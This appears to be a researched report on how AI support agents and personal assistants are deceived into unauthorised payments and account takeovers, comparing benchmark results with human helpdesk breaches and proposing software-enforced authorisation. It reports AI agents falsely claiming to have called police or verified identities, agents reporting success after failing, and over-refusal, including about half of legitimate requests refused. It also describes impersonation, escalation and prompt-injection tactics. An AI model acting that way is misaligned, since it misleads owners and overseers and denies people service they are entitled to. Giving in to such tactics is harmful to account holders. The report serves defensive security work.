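*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as personal assistants. Each assistant looks after one owner's money, messages and passwords in a simulation of more than 30 apps. The attacker, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, writes to the assistant under a false identity, for instance posing as the owner's mother, who says her husband is in the emergency room. It starts with a small request, such as $50 for parking and food, and works up to larger ones. It can only send messages, so it can't change the assistant's instructions or plant text in its tool results. The attack succeeds if the assistant makes an unauthorised payment or gives away credentials.

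The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, have four levels of difficulty. At the first two levels, the attacker knows little about the owner, and the assistant can phone the real mother, who says she is fine. At the third, the attacker knows much more and nobody answers the phone. At the fourth, accomplices answer and confirm the story.

The table shows attack success rates for eight of the models, two of which were also tested with additional safety rules. In the injection columns, the attacker also included commands meant to override the model's instructions. The last column shows the share of suspicious claims that the assistant checked in the Chinese tasks without injection.

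| Model | Chinese | Chinese, with injection | English | English, with injection | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% | 15.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% | 11.5% |
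| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% | 15.3% |
| GLM-5 with safety rules | 36.9% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% | 31.6% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 9.9% |

GPT-6 resisted deceptive callers best on the Chinese tasks, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, did worst. The ranking changed in English, where Gemini 3.1 did best and GPT-5.4 gave in more than twice as often as it did in Chinese. A company can't assume that a model tested in one language will give in at the same rate in another.

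Adding prompt injection made most models easier to fool, but Opus 4.6 became harder to fool in both languages. He and colleagues think that detecting the injected commands made it more cautious. Against such a model, an attacker would do better to lie without injecting commands.

Without added rules, models checked an average of about 14.5% of the claims they could have verified, and none checked more than 32%, even though the standard instructions required every assistant to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most but still gave in on three quarters of the Chinese tasks. In one English conversation, it contacted all five people or services it could ask, got a false confirmation from each, and paid out $6,550.

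Attackers' success rates rose sharply at the third level, where the assistant could no longer reach anyone. He and colleagues conclude that being able to verify is the main defence. That is plausible, but the third level also gives the attacker much more personal information and a longer series of requests, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of these three changes.

The fourth level resembles the Instagram takeovers, in which the verification code went to the attacker's mailbox, so he controlled the result of the check. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents under attack, describes a similar weakness in two agents that had correctly rejected a suspicious email. They could confirm identities only on platforms that an attacker might have compromised.

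### What a safety prompt changes

For two of the models, He and colleagues added five security rules to the assistant's instructions, including verifying the requester's identity before any transfer and never entering a password on an outside page.

When the attacker used only false stories, the rules cut the share of Chinese tasks on which GPT-5.4 gave in from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. In English, the share fell from 43.1% to 16.3%. The rules helped much less when the attacker added prompt injection. GPT-5.4 then gave in on 45.0% of the Chinese tasks and 70.6% of the English ones, compared with 72.5% in English without the rules. A company that tested its agent only with false stories in Chinese would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk.

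The low rates also came with frequent refusals of legitimate requests. He et al. gave the assistants 40 legitimate requests in each language, with relatives available to confirm them. Even without the additional rules, GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of the Chinese requests and completed only 27.5%. With the rules, it refused 55.0%, which would be too many for a customer support agent.

The rules reduced GLM-5's attack success rate on the Chinese tasks from 61.8% to 36.9%, and it still completed 90.0% of the legitimate requests, nearly always after checking them first. Its attack success rate was far higher than GPT-5.4's, but it was much better at telling honest requests from dishonest ones. Refusals alone can look like good judgement, as they did with the two agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Those agents recognised the pressure and the appeal to authority in the email, but never seriously considered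 that the claim might be true.

Training can also help a model tell deceptive callers from honest ones. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B in simulated conversations with an attacker whose methods improved over time, and rewarded it for verifying claims and completing honest requests. The success rate of attacks on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, while the model completed 87.5% of the legitimate requests.

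### Steps the model never took

Some assistants falsely told the attacker that they had already called the police. He et al. counted every claim of a completed action that had no matching tool call. Over the 160 Chinese tasks without injection, they found 54 such claims by GPT-6, 195 by Opus 4.6 and 287 by Gemini 3.1. One conversation can contain several of these claims.

They also argue that safety rules can teach a model to talk about security without practising it, because GLM-5's false claims rose from 187 to 221 when they added the rules. The evidence is weak. GLM-5's count barely changed in English, from 130 to 131, and GPT-5.4's fell in both languages. The counts also came from a model that agreed well but not perfectly with human annotators on a sample of 100 conversations, and it sometimes counted a conditional statement as a claim.

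An agent that falsely tells a scammer the police are on their way may do the owner no harm, but the same habit is harmful in customer service. A customer who is wrongly told that a refund has gone through will stop asking for it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success after failing, including in customer service tasks.

An unfounded claim to have verified someone's identity is worse, because another agent or a member of support staff taking over the conversation may read it and reset the password. The record of tool calls shows whether any check took place, so the software should consult that record before allowing a privileged action.

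### Tests set in customer service

SEA's main limitation as evidence about support agents is that it tests personal assistants, which protect their owner. The attacker in SEA is an outsider who wants something from the owner, and refusing him does little harm. An attacker approaches a company's support agent as a customer, and the agent's job is to help customers, but it may also have stricter procedures and better records to check his story against. Attackers' success rates against support agents could therefore be higher or lower than in SEA. The simulation also leaves out two-factor authentication and limits on repeated requests, which a real company might have. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) goes beyond SEA's text-only conversations, but it also tests personal assistants.

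In 2024, Yao and colleagues published tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent gets a company's written policy, a set of tools and a customer database, and talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The successor to tau-bench, tau²-bench, adds a telecoms company, where the customer has to carry out some of the steps, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). The customers in tau-bench may ask for things the policy forbids, but they don't plan how to deceive the agent. A high score therefore shows that an agent can follow a policy with ordinary customers, but shows little about its security.

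For *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues turned some of the tau-bench tasks into attacks. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public competition on the security firm Gray Swan AI's platform. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute. For *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), Jingyu Zhang wrote 100 messages in which customers seek refunds or other benefits they aren't entitled to. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues built a simulated shop for *TACT-Bench* (2026), with an agent that has 33 tools.

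| Test | Attacker | What counted as a breach | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakash and colleagues | A model that has read the company's policy | The agent carries out the forbidden action | Five, including GPT-4o | Airline 53.8% to 80.0%; shop 2.5% to 31.7% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 people competing for prizes | Any of 44 policy violations, from leaked records to banned content | 22 | 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect |
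| Zhang | Prepared messages | Two models judge that the first reply complies | Five, including GPT-5 | 6.5% to 26.5% |
| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | A model that can't see the policy | The agent takes a forbidden action, or leaves permitted work undone | Six, including Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% to 48.4% |

The contrast between the airline and the shop is the most useful result for account recovery. GPT-4o gave in to 70.0% of single attempts at the airline and 2.5% at the shop. At the airline, the attacker might falsely claim to have bought insurance and hope the agent believed him. At the shop, the agent had to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action and had a tool for doing so. A plain rule backed by a tool is probably easier for a model to follow than one that depends on the customer's story, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Even so, Qwen2.5 broke the shop's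 rule in 31.7% of attempts.

When the simulated customer simply asked, without using a deceptive strategy, GPT-4o still broke the airline's policy in 42.5% of attempts.

In one of the competition's scenarios, a medical clerk agent could look up any of 100 patients, and only its written instructions limited it to the current user's records. Participants had to get it to disclose another patient's records. The agent was a confused deputy, and a lookup tool restricted to the current patient would have made the attack impossible.

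The competition also shows that the success rate depends on whether one counts attempts or sessions. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, about 3.4%, produced violations. The organisers report an overall rate of 12.7% because they divided successes by sessions, which can each contain many attempts. They then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single attack produced violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attacks were enough to produce violations in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already succeeded at least once, so the replay shows what a well-prepared attacker can do, and an average fraudster would do worse.

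Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer in the competition. Zhang likewise found that GPT-5 complied more often than the older GPT-4o (22.5% versus 8.5%). His results should be read with some caution because he scored only the first reply and gave the agents no tools, and an agent that agrees to a refund might still not issue it. The two models that judged the replies were also among the five he tested. As in the test by Nakash and colleagues, the airline agents were the easiest to exploit, with a rate of about 56%.

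*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition, in which attackers could only plant text in material that the agent reads. Some models withstood every attack in some scenarios, whereas every model had failed in every scenario of the 2025 competition. Models may have improved, but the two competitions used different tasks.

### A friendly first request

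Of these tests, Hashemi Rad and colleagues' has the most realistic attacker, because he hasn't seen the company's internal policy and real fraudsters rarely have. The test's failure rates overstate how often the agent did something forbidden, because they also count cases in which it resisted the attack but then didn't finish a permitted task.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed more often against a more skilled attacker. It failed in 11.8% of the cases when the simulated customer had a goal but no planned approach, and in 28.2% when the customer had a prepared story and a list of tactics to try after each refusal.

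Making an unrelated, honest request first was even more effective, raising the average failure rate across the six models from about 39% to 56%. In one example, the customer asks the agent to let a registered person collect an order, which the policy allows, and then to reissue a gift card balance to a new email address, which it doesn't. Showing two of the models the full policy again just before the attack didn't lower their failure rate. Granting the first request is no reason to grant the second, and software that checks each privileged action separately would apply the same rules however friendly the conversation had been.

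An agent can tell a fraudulent refund from an honest one only by checking the details against the policy, because both use the same tool call. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that customer service agents carried out undisguised malicious requests only when these involved financial fraud. When the researchers optimised their direct attacks, 95.0% of the fraud attempts succeeded against both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

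*DUMA-Bench* (2026) includes a task that closely resembles account recovery, in which a caller claims to have a manager's authorisation to change an email address. The benchmark also includes a customer who properly verifies their identity and asks for a refund, so an agent can't do well by refusing everyone.

### What retries do to a low rate

A low success rate per attempt can still be too high for a service that lets people try again. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts, by the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nakash and colleagues ran every scenario four times, so their results can be compared with the formula. For GPT-4o at the airline, the single-attempt rate was 70.0%, which the formula raises to 99% over four attempts. The actual rate was 85.0%, because all four attempts failed in three of the 20 scenarios. At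 the shop, the single-attempt rate was 2.5%, and the four-attempt rate was 6.7% rather than the 9.6% given by the formula. The shop results include three successes in 120 conversations, two of them in the same scenario.

The formula overestimates here because some scenarios are easy to exploit and others are very hard. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every account falls to one attempt in 100, or that one account in 100 falls every time and the rest never do. In the second case, 100 attempts on Ana's account have only a 1% chance of success, because repeated attempts don't help if her account isn't vulnerable. But an attacker who doesn't much mind whose account they take, such as someone collecting usernames to sell, can try 100 accounts once each and have about a 63% chance of at least one success in both cases.

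Attackers also learn, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The simulated attackers in the test by Nakash and colleagues didn't adapt from one conversation to the next, while the people in the competition could see at once whether an attack had worked. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on others, so a fraudster can practise on his own model before contacting the company. Nakash and colleagues found that a firm refusal usually ended the attack, but that refusal may not carry over if the attacker opens a new chat.

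GPT-5.4's single failure in 160 Chinese tasks is also hard to translate into a risk because one failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.016% to 3.4%, and those rates imply very different risks if a caller can retry.

| True rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 independent attempts | In 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016% (lower limit) | 0.16% | 1.6% |
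| 0.625% (the measured rate) | 6% | 47% |
| 3.4% (upper limit) | 29% | 97% |

Even this range is calculated as if the 160 tasks were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet. The researchers wrote all of the tasks, and a single model played the attacker and gave up after five refusals in a row. With the same rules, GPT-5.4 gave in on 16.3% of the English tasks, nearly five times the range's upper limit.

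## How support agents compare with human support staff

The benchmarks measure how often attacks on models succeed, but a company considering a support agent also needs to know how its own staff would have handled the same caller. After the Instagram takeovers, Ian Goldin remarked that chatbots are as open to trickery as human support employees. His remark suggests an objection to much of the worry about agents, which is that they only share a weakness criminals exploited at helpdesks long before companies put models there.

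### Learning what the helpdesk asks

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that targets large companies and the contractors who run their IT helpdesks. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory issued jointly with agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK, describes how the group works. The update of July 2025 explains that it often needs several calls:

1. The group collects details about an employee from social media, leaked databases and commercial research tools.
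2. It makes calls to find out what steps a helpdesk requires for a password reset.
3. It calls employees and helpdesks again to gather the information needed to reset one particular employee's password.
4. It calls as that employee and persuades the helpdesk to reset the password, move the second factor to a device the group controls, or both.

An attacker who calls several times may be able to answer every question on the support worker's list correctly by the last call. Training staff to follow the procedure doesn't help much if the procedure asks for facts that a stranger can look up.

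The group has also called employees while posing as the helpdesk, to get them to read out a one-time passcode. Replacing the helpdesk's staff with an agent would not stop those calls. The advisory draws on FBI investigations up to June 2025 but doesn't estimate how many calls succeed.

### What Clorox says happened on the phone

Clorox, which makes cleaning products, sued the IT services company Cognizant in July 2025 over a cyberattack in August 2023. Cognizant had run Clorox's helpdesk for more than a decade. Clorox alleges a much simpler deception than the one described in the advisory, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

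Clorox says a caller asked the helpdesk on 11 August 2023 to reset the password for an employee's Okta account. The helpdesk worker asked the caller to connect to the company's network first. The caller replied, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," according to one of three partial call transcripts in the lawsuit (Carrier Management, 2025). The worker allegedly reset the network and Okta passwords, and then the Microsoft second factor when the caller said it wasn't working. In further calls that day, the caller had the second factor and the Okta password reset again. The helpdesk also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes.

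Support staff changed one employee's login six times in a day, allegedly without ever checking the caller's identity. The intruder then used the account to find an employee in IT security, and got that person's second factors reset in two more calls. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take almost all its systems offline. It estimates its losses at $380 million.

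Clorox had told Cognizant's staff never to reset a login without verifying the caller. From January 2023, they were supposed to use a verification and self-reset tool called MyID, or ask for the manager's name and the account's username if MyID was unavailable. Scattered Spider collects that kind of information, so a worker who followed the fallback procedure might still have let the same caller in. If the allegations are true, the reset system also let staff change a password without confirmation from MyID, so the check depended on the worker. An agent's identity check depends on the model in the same way when a company puts the rule only in the agent's instructions.

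Cognizant blames Clorox, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of helpdesk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March but let most of the lawsuit continue. The ruling doesn't establish that the remaining allegations are true.

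### An impersonation at Marks & Spencer

Attackers entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that they used "sophisticated impersonation", according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). They posed as a particular person whose details they had, and the entry also involved a third party. In his answer, Norman didn't say whom they deceived or whether that person worked at a helpdesk, so the case is weaker evidence about helpdesks than Clorox's.

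M&S noticed the intruders two days later. It estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Norman believed that the ransomware operation DragonForce was involved. The FBI and CISA say that Scattered Spider has recently used DragonForce's software, which is consistent with the group's involvement in the attack but doesn't prove it.

Norman also said that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems and that an attacker may need to be lucky only once. An attacker can therefore keep trying with people too, by approaching one after another.

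### Support workers who took bribes

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2025) disclosed in May that someone appeared to have obtained customer data by paying several support workers outside the United States to copy it, rather than by deceiving them. The workers used systems they needed for their jobs. Security monitoring had already caught them opening records without a business reason, and Coinbase had dismissed them. It concluded that the incidents belonged to a single campaign only after receiving an extortion email on 11 May.

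The stolen data included names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. The workers couldn't access customers' funds, and no passwords were taken. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, its letter to customers, explains that attackers want such data to appear credible when they try to persuade people to move their money. A thief could also use the data to pass other companies' identity checks. For example, the phone line that De Ceukelaire defeated accepted the last four digits of a Social Security number as proof of identity.

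Coinbase estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, including reimbursements to customers. It announced that it would not pay the $20 million ransom and would instead offer the same sum as a reward for information (*Protecting Our Customers*, 2025). The company said the breach affected less than 1% of its monthly users. Fortune (2025) took this to mean fewer than 80,000 people, a rough estimate because it uses a user count from early 2024. In December, Coinbase's chief executive said a former customer service worker had been arrested in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

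### Staff and agents side by side

This evidence doesn't show whether staff or agents give in to fraudulent requests more often. A fair comparison would present both with the same honest and fraudulent requests under the same rules. The benchmarks described earlier tested only models, and Coinbase's "less than 1%" is a share of customers, not of requests or workers. The cases above leave out the fraudulent calls that staff refused, which rarely lead to lawsuits, so the public record probably makes staff look worse than they are.

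The differences in how they work are clearer.

| | Support staff | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a caller | Depends on the worker and the training | Depends on the model, the language and the wording |
| Bribery | Possible | Impossible, but someone could bribe the people who configure it |
| Consistency | A worker can skip a rule | A model can too, unless the rule is in code |
| Speed and number of attempts | Usually one caller per worker at a time | Many conversations at once, day and night |
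| Spread of one flaw | One worker, or everyone a contractor has trained badly | Every account the agent serves, and sometimes every company that uses the product |
| Records | Recordings and access logs, if the company keeps them | Full text and every tool call, if the company keeps them |
| Noticing something odd | Can use anything in the call and warn colleagues | Can use only what the software gives it |
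| Reaching a person | During opening hours | Only if the company offers a way to do so |

An attacker may take over more accounts through a language-model agent than through human staff, even if the agent is harder to deceive, because he can make more attempts. As an invented example, suppose he can make six phone calls an hour and deceives staff in one call out of ten, which gives him an average of 0.6 accounts an hour. If the agent is deceived in only one chat out of 1,000, but he can open 1,000 chats an hour, he gets an average of one account an hour. Limiting him to six chats an hour would reduce this to about one account a week, though a real attacker would try to get around the limit by posing as many different customers.

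Human staff can miss signs of an attack, though they are often said to be better than agents at noticing them. Clorox argues that the caller's claim of a broken second factor, right after two missing passwords, should have been a warning. By its account, nobody at the helpdesk reacted to that or to the repeated resets. A simple program could count six changes to one login in a day, whether a worker or an agent made them. Staff have an advantage with unfamiliar tricks, because a worker who feels uneasy about a call can ask a colleague or warn the team. An agent usually starts each conversation without knowing what happened in the others.

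Agents can keep better records than human staff. A company can search the tool calls from thousands of chats for password resets made without a prior identity check, which is harder to do with phone recordings. However, records help only once someone examines them. Clorox's recordings became evidence in a lawsuit two years after the attack, and the Instagram takeovers went on for six weeks before Meta stopped them.

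A support agent that answers during the night may be less useful to a victim than a person who answers the next morning. Some people who lost their Instagram accounts couldn't reach anyone at Meta with the power to help. But staffed phone lines aren't always open. The call centre that Coinbase set up for affected customers was open from 9 am to 9 pm on weekdays, so someone who called after it closed on a Friday would have had to wait until Monday, although customers could also write to Coinbase through its app or by email.

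### The best case for agents

Clorox's complaint, if accurate, is a good argument for automation. Clorox's helpdesk manager met Cognizant's managers every week to discuss rules and updates. Seven months after the new procedure took effect, the worker allegedly followed neither it nor the old one. The worker also allegedly failed to send the required emails telling the employee and the employee's manager about the reset. Software could have applied the new procedure to every request from the first day and sent those emails.

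A company can also fix an agent faster than it can retrain helpdesk staff. Meta switched off its recovery tool on the day it says it identified the problem, and ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts within a week of Costello's report. The Coinbase attackers bribed workers who could open customer records. If an agent handled routine requests and staff no longer needed to open those records, attackers would have fewer people to bribe.

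These advantages come mostly from the software around the model. Models don't uniformly apply an identity rule in their instructions. GPT-5.4, for example, gave in far more often in English than in Chinese. A company could use the same software to restrict what its staff can do. Clorox could have blocked password resets until MyID had confirmed the caller, and an exchange like Coinbase could show workers only the record of a customer who had just contacted them. If a company compares a well-protected agent with a helpdesk that has neither safeguard, it will credit the model with benefits that its staff could also have.

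### The best case against them

Clorox says the attacker needed five calls to take over two employees' accounts. At Instagram, one missing check exposed about 20,000 accounts. But the number of accounts is a poor measure of harm. One of the two Clorox accounts had privileged access, and the company blames the attack for hundreds of millions of dollars in losses.

Agents with the same model and settings are more likely than human workers to make the same mistake. A caller has to persuade a human worker each time, and one worker may refuse what another allowed. Human helpdesks can still share weaknesses. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider abuses the trusted access of contracted helpdesks and sometimes breaks into outside services that can reach several potential targets. A contractor with poor security practices may expose many of its clients.

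Agents may also follow instructions hidden in a ticket or a sales form, as they did in Costello's and Noma's tests, which support staff would be unlikely to do. This technique, indirect prompt injection, gives an attacker a way in that the human helpdesk didn't have. The objection that agents only inherit an old weakness therefore holds only for false stories, which have long worked on people.

### Why the phone line stays

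Many companies keep their human helpdesk staff when they add an agent. ServiceNow's specialist passes incidents it can't solve to staff, and Lenovo's chatbot could transfer customers to a person. Some people can't use a chat, and others have lost the phone or mailbox that the agent would use to verify them. An agent also needs working systems. M&S shut down many of its systems to contain the attack, and its general counsel, Nick Folland, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that companies should be able to run on pen and paper for a while.

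If the phone line keeps its powers, an attacker can choose between two routes or try both. Suppose he has a chance *p* of deceiving the staff and *q* of deceiving the agent, with one independent attempt at each. His chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving the staff (*p*) and an independent 2% chance of deceiving the agent (*q*), the chance of deceiving at least one of them is 11.8%. Adding the agent therefore raises the risk from 10% to 11.8%, even though the agent is five times harder to deceive, because the attacker can still call the staff.

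Using an agent also changes the mix of requests that reach staff. Suppose a helpdesk receives 1,000 requests a month, ten of them fraudulent. If an agent handles 800 of the honest ones, staff receive the other 200, including all ten fraudulent ones, and the fraudulent share of their requests rises from 1% to 5%. The higher share might make staff more alert, but many of the remaining honest callers also lack the usual proof of identity, so they sound more like fraudsters than the average caller did before.

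In 2023, Clorox employees could reset a password themselves through MyID or call the helpdesk, and the intruder called the helpdesk. As with the phone lines De Ceukelaire tested, the company would have to require proof from callers as strong as MyID's check, or stop allowing password resets by phone. Ending phone resets would leave nobody to help an employee who can't get through the automated check.

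## Checks that do not depend on the model

A company with both a phone line and a language-model support agent can hold them to the same standard by sending every privileged action through a single program. Even if a caller persuades the worker or the model, the program changes the password only if it finds proof that the caller owns the account. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that pass work to one another, states the principle as "the model proposes, the runtime disposes", where the runtime is the ordinary software that carries out tool calls.

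### Offering a tool and authorising a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the model is allowed to make a particular call with a particular account or amount. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's because the request had the right format. Developers can add this check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't classify its absence as a vulnerability.

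His own program, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It refuses a call if the tool isn't on the company's list, if a value such as the destination account isn't one the company has approved, or if the amount is above a ceiling. The company can also require a call to include a key that stops the same refund from going out twice. If any error occurs, ScopeGate refuses the call.

Such a check matters most for cheaper models, which a company with many customers has good reason to choose. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of attacks on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

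Mellafe Zuvic insists that the rules must never come from the model, even indirectly. That condition is easy to break in account recovery. If an agent changes the phone number on Ana's account because of something a stranger typed, a code sent later to "the phone on file" does not show that the person who enters it is Ana.

### One recovery request, worked through

Suppose that Ana's account at the shop normally requires a password and a code from her phone. She has forgotten the password and lost the mailbox that receives reset links. She still has the phone, and a recovery code she printed when she opened the account. A safe procedure could go like this:

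1. Ana tells the agent what happened. The agent can explain the procedure, but its only way to start a recovery is a tool that opens a page run by the login system. Ana enters her username there, and the server ties the session to her account number. Nothing in the chat can change that number afterwards.
2. The login system sends a code to the phone on file. Ana enters it on the page together with her printed code. A program compares both codes and records the result, and the model sees neither.
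3. Ana enters her new email address, and the login system sends a code there too. This catches typing errors but doesn't count as proof that she owns the account.
4. The agent requests the change. Its tool has no field for an account, so the software takes the account from the session and looks up what Ana has proved.
5. The login system warns every contact on file, including the old mailbox. Each warning explains how to cancel the change.
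6. The change takes effect after three days.
7. If Ana has lost her phone as well, the agent can only open a case for a trained member of staff.

The decision in step 4 fits on one line. Let *P*(*s*) be the set of proofs that the login system has recorded for session *s*, and *Q*(*x*) the set that action *x* requires. The software allows the action only if

*Q*(*x*) ⊆ *P*(*s*)

For Ana, *Q* contains the phone code and the printed code. The model can request *x*, but nothing it writes can add a proof to *P*(*s*).

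A stranger who knows Ana's username gets through step 1, but in step 2 the code goes to Ana's phone. Even if he convinces the model that he is Ana, he gains nothing, because the model has no tool that skips this step. He could still phone her, pose as the shop and ask her to read out both codes. If she does, the warnings and the delay give her three days to realise her mistake. An intruder who already reads her old mailbox could delete the warning there, so the warning on her phone matters more.

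### The same procedure under NIST's and OWASP's guidance

NIST also requires two proofs to recover an account that uses two-factor authentication. The owner can supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, or one recovery code plus a login method that still works, as Ana does. The owner can instead repeat the original identity check, but most shops never did one, so they have nothing to compare a passport with.

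The rules also limit a code's validity to 10 minutes if it is sent by text message or phone call, and to 24 hours if it is sent by email. A printed code must contain at least 64 random bits. The warning must tell the owner whom to contact if they didn't make the request. NIST mentions that recovery may involve long waiting times but doesn't require a delay, so step 6 goes further than the guidelines.

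Before adding a new login method, such as a second phone, the owner must authenticate at the level the account already supports, or at the new method's level if that is lower. NIST also requires a notice through a channel separate from the one used to add the method. An agent that registered a new phone as a second factor for anyone who knew Ana's password would break the authentication rule.

NIST doesn't count any code that people type in as resistant to phishing, because an impostor can pass it on. It classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", so an organisation that uses them must explain the risk and offer an alternative. NIST also forbids recognising people by their voice, even though this would be convenient on a phone line.

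*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security non-profit OWASP, covers systems that have more functions, permissions or autonomy than their work needs, so that a wrong or manipulated output can cause damage. It advises companies to have the systems behind the agent check that every request is authorised, and to carry out requests with the permissions of the user concerned. Singh and colleagues connect excessive agency to two entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, missing authorisation (CWE-862) and missing authentication (CWE-306), which can both occur in software without a language model.

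Excessive agency rose from sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks to third in September 2026, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The new ranking compares experts' judgement with thousands of recorded incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said security must be designed on the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" (OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026)).

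### Soft and hard boundaries

Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* divides protections into two kinds. A soft boundary relies on a model to recognise and refuse an attack, through training, a filter or written instructions, such as telling the agent to verify Ana before changing her address. A hard boundary is ordinary software that makes an action impossible, such as a tool with no account field.

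An attacker gets past a hard boundary through a software bug, which a programmer can fix. A soft boundary works on probabilities, so some malicious input will always get through even when the system works as designed.

Salesforce's assistant Einstein had a hard boundary. It displayed record search results in a table without passing them to the model, so instructions planted in a record shouldn't have reached the model. But Zenity apparently got around this with a support request that got Einstein to rewrite customers' email addresses. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Salesforce fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025.

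An early version of ScopeGate also had a bug. It tested only whether a payment was above the ceiling, so it accepted the special value "not a number", which is never above anything. Mellafe Zuvic found this in testing and now requires a real number within the permitted range, which closes that particular gap regardless of what an attacker writes to the model.

Zenity Labs concedes that hard boundaries make agents less useful, and says vendors have removed several of them under commercial pressure. It also gives the best argument for soft boundaries, which is that models keep getting better at enforcing them and might one day do so strictly. Zenity sells protection for agents, but Brauchler (2025) took a similar view in the Black Hat talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, calling guardrails statistical measures that should only supplement other controls.

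How much a hard boundary reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. A research assistant that can't open web pages loses most of its usefulness, but a support agent that can't choose which account it changes loses almost none, because honest customers only need it to change their own.

### Other measures and what they leave open

**The requester's permissions.** An agent that acts with the requester's permissions can't give them data they aren't allowed to see, as Ben's request for another team's ticket showed. The same idea applies when agents call other agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits the last agent in a chain to permissions that everyone in the chain holds, and *DelegateGuard* lets an agent pass on only permissions it holds.

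A locked-out user has no permissions to lend, so the software has to issue a permission for one action on one account, based on what Ana has proved. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues permissions of this kind. In its banking example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call.

**Fewer tools.** Nobody can trick an agent into using a tool it doesn't have. OWASP recommends replacing broad tools with narrow ones, so that an agent that summarises email can't send any. An agent's remaining tools still need checks on the values it passes to them. Tenable's booking agent needed its editing tool to change travel dates, but it also used that tool to change the price.

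**Separating untrusted text from tools.** A company can use one component that reads untrusted text but cannot call tools, and another that calls tools but does not read that text. The first component still has to pass some information to the second, such as an order number or a payee, and an attacker may have supplied it. AgentCap therefore records where each value came from and rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text.

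This works well when the person giving the task is honest and the danger lies in a document, but in customer support that person may be the attacker. If AgentCap treated the chat as trusted, it would accept a stranger's new email address for Ana's account, and if it treated the chat as untrusted, it would reject Ana's own new address too. Checking where a value came from therefore can't replace verifying who is asking.

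**Attempt limits.** OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that reduce damage without preventing it. Suppose a company allows ten guesses a day per account, counted across chat, phone and email, with a new six-digit code for each guess. An attacker then has about one chance in 100,000 of getting into any one account each day. If he tries 100,000 accounts, he can expect to get into about one a day, so the company must also monitor failed guesses across all accounts.

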